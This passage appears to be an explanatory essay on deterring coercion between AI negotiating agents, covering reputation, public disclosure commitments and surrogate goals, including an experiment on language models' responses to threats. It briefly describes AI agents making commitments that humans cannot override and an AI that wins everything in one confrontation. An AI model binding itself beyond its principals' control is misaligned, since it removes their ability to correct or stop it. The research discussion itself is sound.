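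For reputation to restrain a coercer, news of the coercion has to get from the victim's agent to other counterparts. Suppose the agent tells its principal 80 per cent of the time, the principal publishes 20 per cent of what it hears, and others can identify the coercer in 70 per cent of published cases. The chance that they learn who did it is

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.11

The supplier in the earlier example would hold back only if it expected more than about 22 per cent of episodes to become public. The chance here is lower, so it would go ahead. Making the agent fully candid would raise the chance only to 14 per cent. If principals instead published twice as often, the chance would reach 22.4 per cent, just enough to deter the supplier. These inputs are invented, but the human evidence suggests that publication by principals is the step least likely to happen.

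The argument that reputation deters coercion has other weaknesses besides victims' silence. Publicity can even help a coercer whose counterparts have no one else to deal with. Kokotajlo also points to the folk theorem, a result in game theory showing that repeated dealings can sustain many outcomes, including some in which one side takes nearly everything because the other expects punishment if it objects. And an AI system that can win everything in one confrontation has no future dealings that a bad reputation could harm.

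AI systems may be able to commit themselves more easily than people can, since a program can bind itself by changing its code. According to Hammond and colleagues, some commitments are credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate to AI agents. A principal that gives up control for this reason may learn of a threat only after its agent has given in or the other side has carried out the threat.

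### Whether a public promise to disclose would help

The manufacturer could promise in advance to publish every concession its agents make under threat. A supplier that believed the promise would expect to lose other customers if its threat succeeded. The manufacturer would also have more reason to refuse, since conceding would publicly show that it gives in to threats. The promise would not need to be fully reliable, as long as it raised the chance of publication above the 22 per cent threshold.

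Once the manufacturer has given in, it would rather keep quiet, and the supplier can make silence part of the demand. If the manufacturer announces nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its promise to disclose or had nothing to report. Suppliers will expect this, so the promise alone may not deter them.

Automatic publication would be harder to undo. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) studies AI systems whose built-in rules act as commitments that restrict only the user, so the counterparty does not have to agree. The paper notes that firms can publicly disclose which systems their agents run on, and that personal agents can identify themselves to one another. The manufacturer could use an agent whose concessions take effect only once an outside log has recorded them, and let suppliers inspect that rule before they negotiate. A supplier could still threaten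 a manager instead of the agent.

The agent would also have to recognise a threat. Baumann observes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that it is quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade. If the rule for identifying threats is too narrow, coercers will phrase theirs as offers, and if it is too broad, honest suppliers will end up on a public list for bargaining hard. Publishing every deal avoids this judgement but shows competitors what the manufacturer pays.

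Delaying publication for repairs need not weaken the promise much. Suppose the log becomes public three months after a concession, and the supplier values a dollar received in three months at 97 cents today. Its expected loss from exposure falls from $45 million to about $43.7 million, which raises the share of episodes that must become public from 22.2 to 22.9 per cent. The greater danger is that the supplier uses those three months to extort other customers, so the log should trigger an immediate alert to the agent's developer.

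If only a few firms make the promise, a coercer can choose victims that haven't. Widespread promises would do more to restore reputation as a check on coercers, but only on those with honest business to lose. They would not restrain a ransomware gang, or an AI system that expected no further dealings.

### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to make a threat harmless if the coercer carries it out. In Baumann's example, Alice fears for her life, so she adopts the extra goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A coercer can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still give in, ideally just as often as before. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

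People can't easily change what they care about, but developers may be able to change what an AI agent cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Say the advertisements would cost Bob $5,000, his agent refuses half of all threats, and the rival always carries out a refused threat. Bob's expected loss from the advertisements is then $2,500, and it falls to zero if the rival threatens to burn the money instead. Bob's agent still gives in to half of the threats, so Bob leaves the market as often as before.

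Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could be made to give in to a threat to burn the threatener's own money as often as they normally give in to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with matching threats of both kinds. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money if the owner refuses.

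The simplest of the four methods was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. A third used three prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and one to generate a response to the rewritten version. Because the third prompt left out the original threat, the model could not dismiss it as harmless. The fourth method added training for the rewriting step.

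Fine-tuning and the three-step methods brought the two response rates close together, while the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested 1,216 situations that involved burning money but no threat, where the new goal should not have changed the models' choices. The three-step methods changed those choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by more than 10 points when models had to answer without reasoning first.

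The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some initially seemed inclined never to give in, and others gave in even to pointless threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues adjusted the instructions to get more varied and sensible responses. More importantly, no opponent chose which threat to make. The results show that developers can make an agent respond as if it cared about burned money, but not that a coercer would believe that the agent cared.

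### Whether a surrogate goal must be publicly known

A secret surrogate goal does nothing, because coercers choose threats based on what they believe the target cares about. If the rival has never heard of Bob's new goal, or thinks it is a trick, he will threaten to run the advertisements. Bob is then usually no worse off than he was without the goal. For the goal to work, every likely coercer has to know about it and believe it is real. Since Bob seldom knows who they will be, he probably has to announce it publicly.

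But an agent that already has the goal has a reason to hide it, since revealing it may invite threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. Developers could also build the goal into an AI system from the start, and other advanced systems might be able to verify the goal by running a faithful simulation.

Timing may also matter because, according to CLR, surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the surrogate has something to lose when a dispute turns into threats, so it has less reason to inflate its demands. If a principal sets the demands first, knowing that threats will later target the surrogate, it has less to lose by asking for more. Its counterparts may suspect this and refuse to go along with the surrogate.

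A public surrogate goal could also attract more threats. Spreading false rumours may be illegal, while burning one's own money often is not, so a coercer might prefer to threaten the surrogate goal even when both threats cost the same. Baumann wants a surrogate that makes threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to arrange because one or both sides usually lack full information about how attractive different threats are (Baumann, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*).

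Surrogate threats may also make the coercer less afraid of exposure. Bob has no right to stop a rival from burning its own money, so a court might not call the threat extortion, and other customers might find it merely odd. The rival could then extract the same concession with less risk to its reputation.

If Bob announces that his agent gave in to a threat against its surrogate goal, he provides evidence that the goal is real, but he also identifies himself as someone whose agent gives in to threats. The agent's developer could instead publish test results comparing its responses to ordinary and surrogate threats. This would support the claim that the goal is real without naming anyone whose agent had given in, though coercers would also learn how often the agent gives in.
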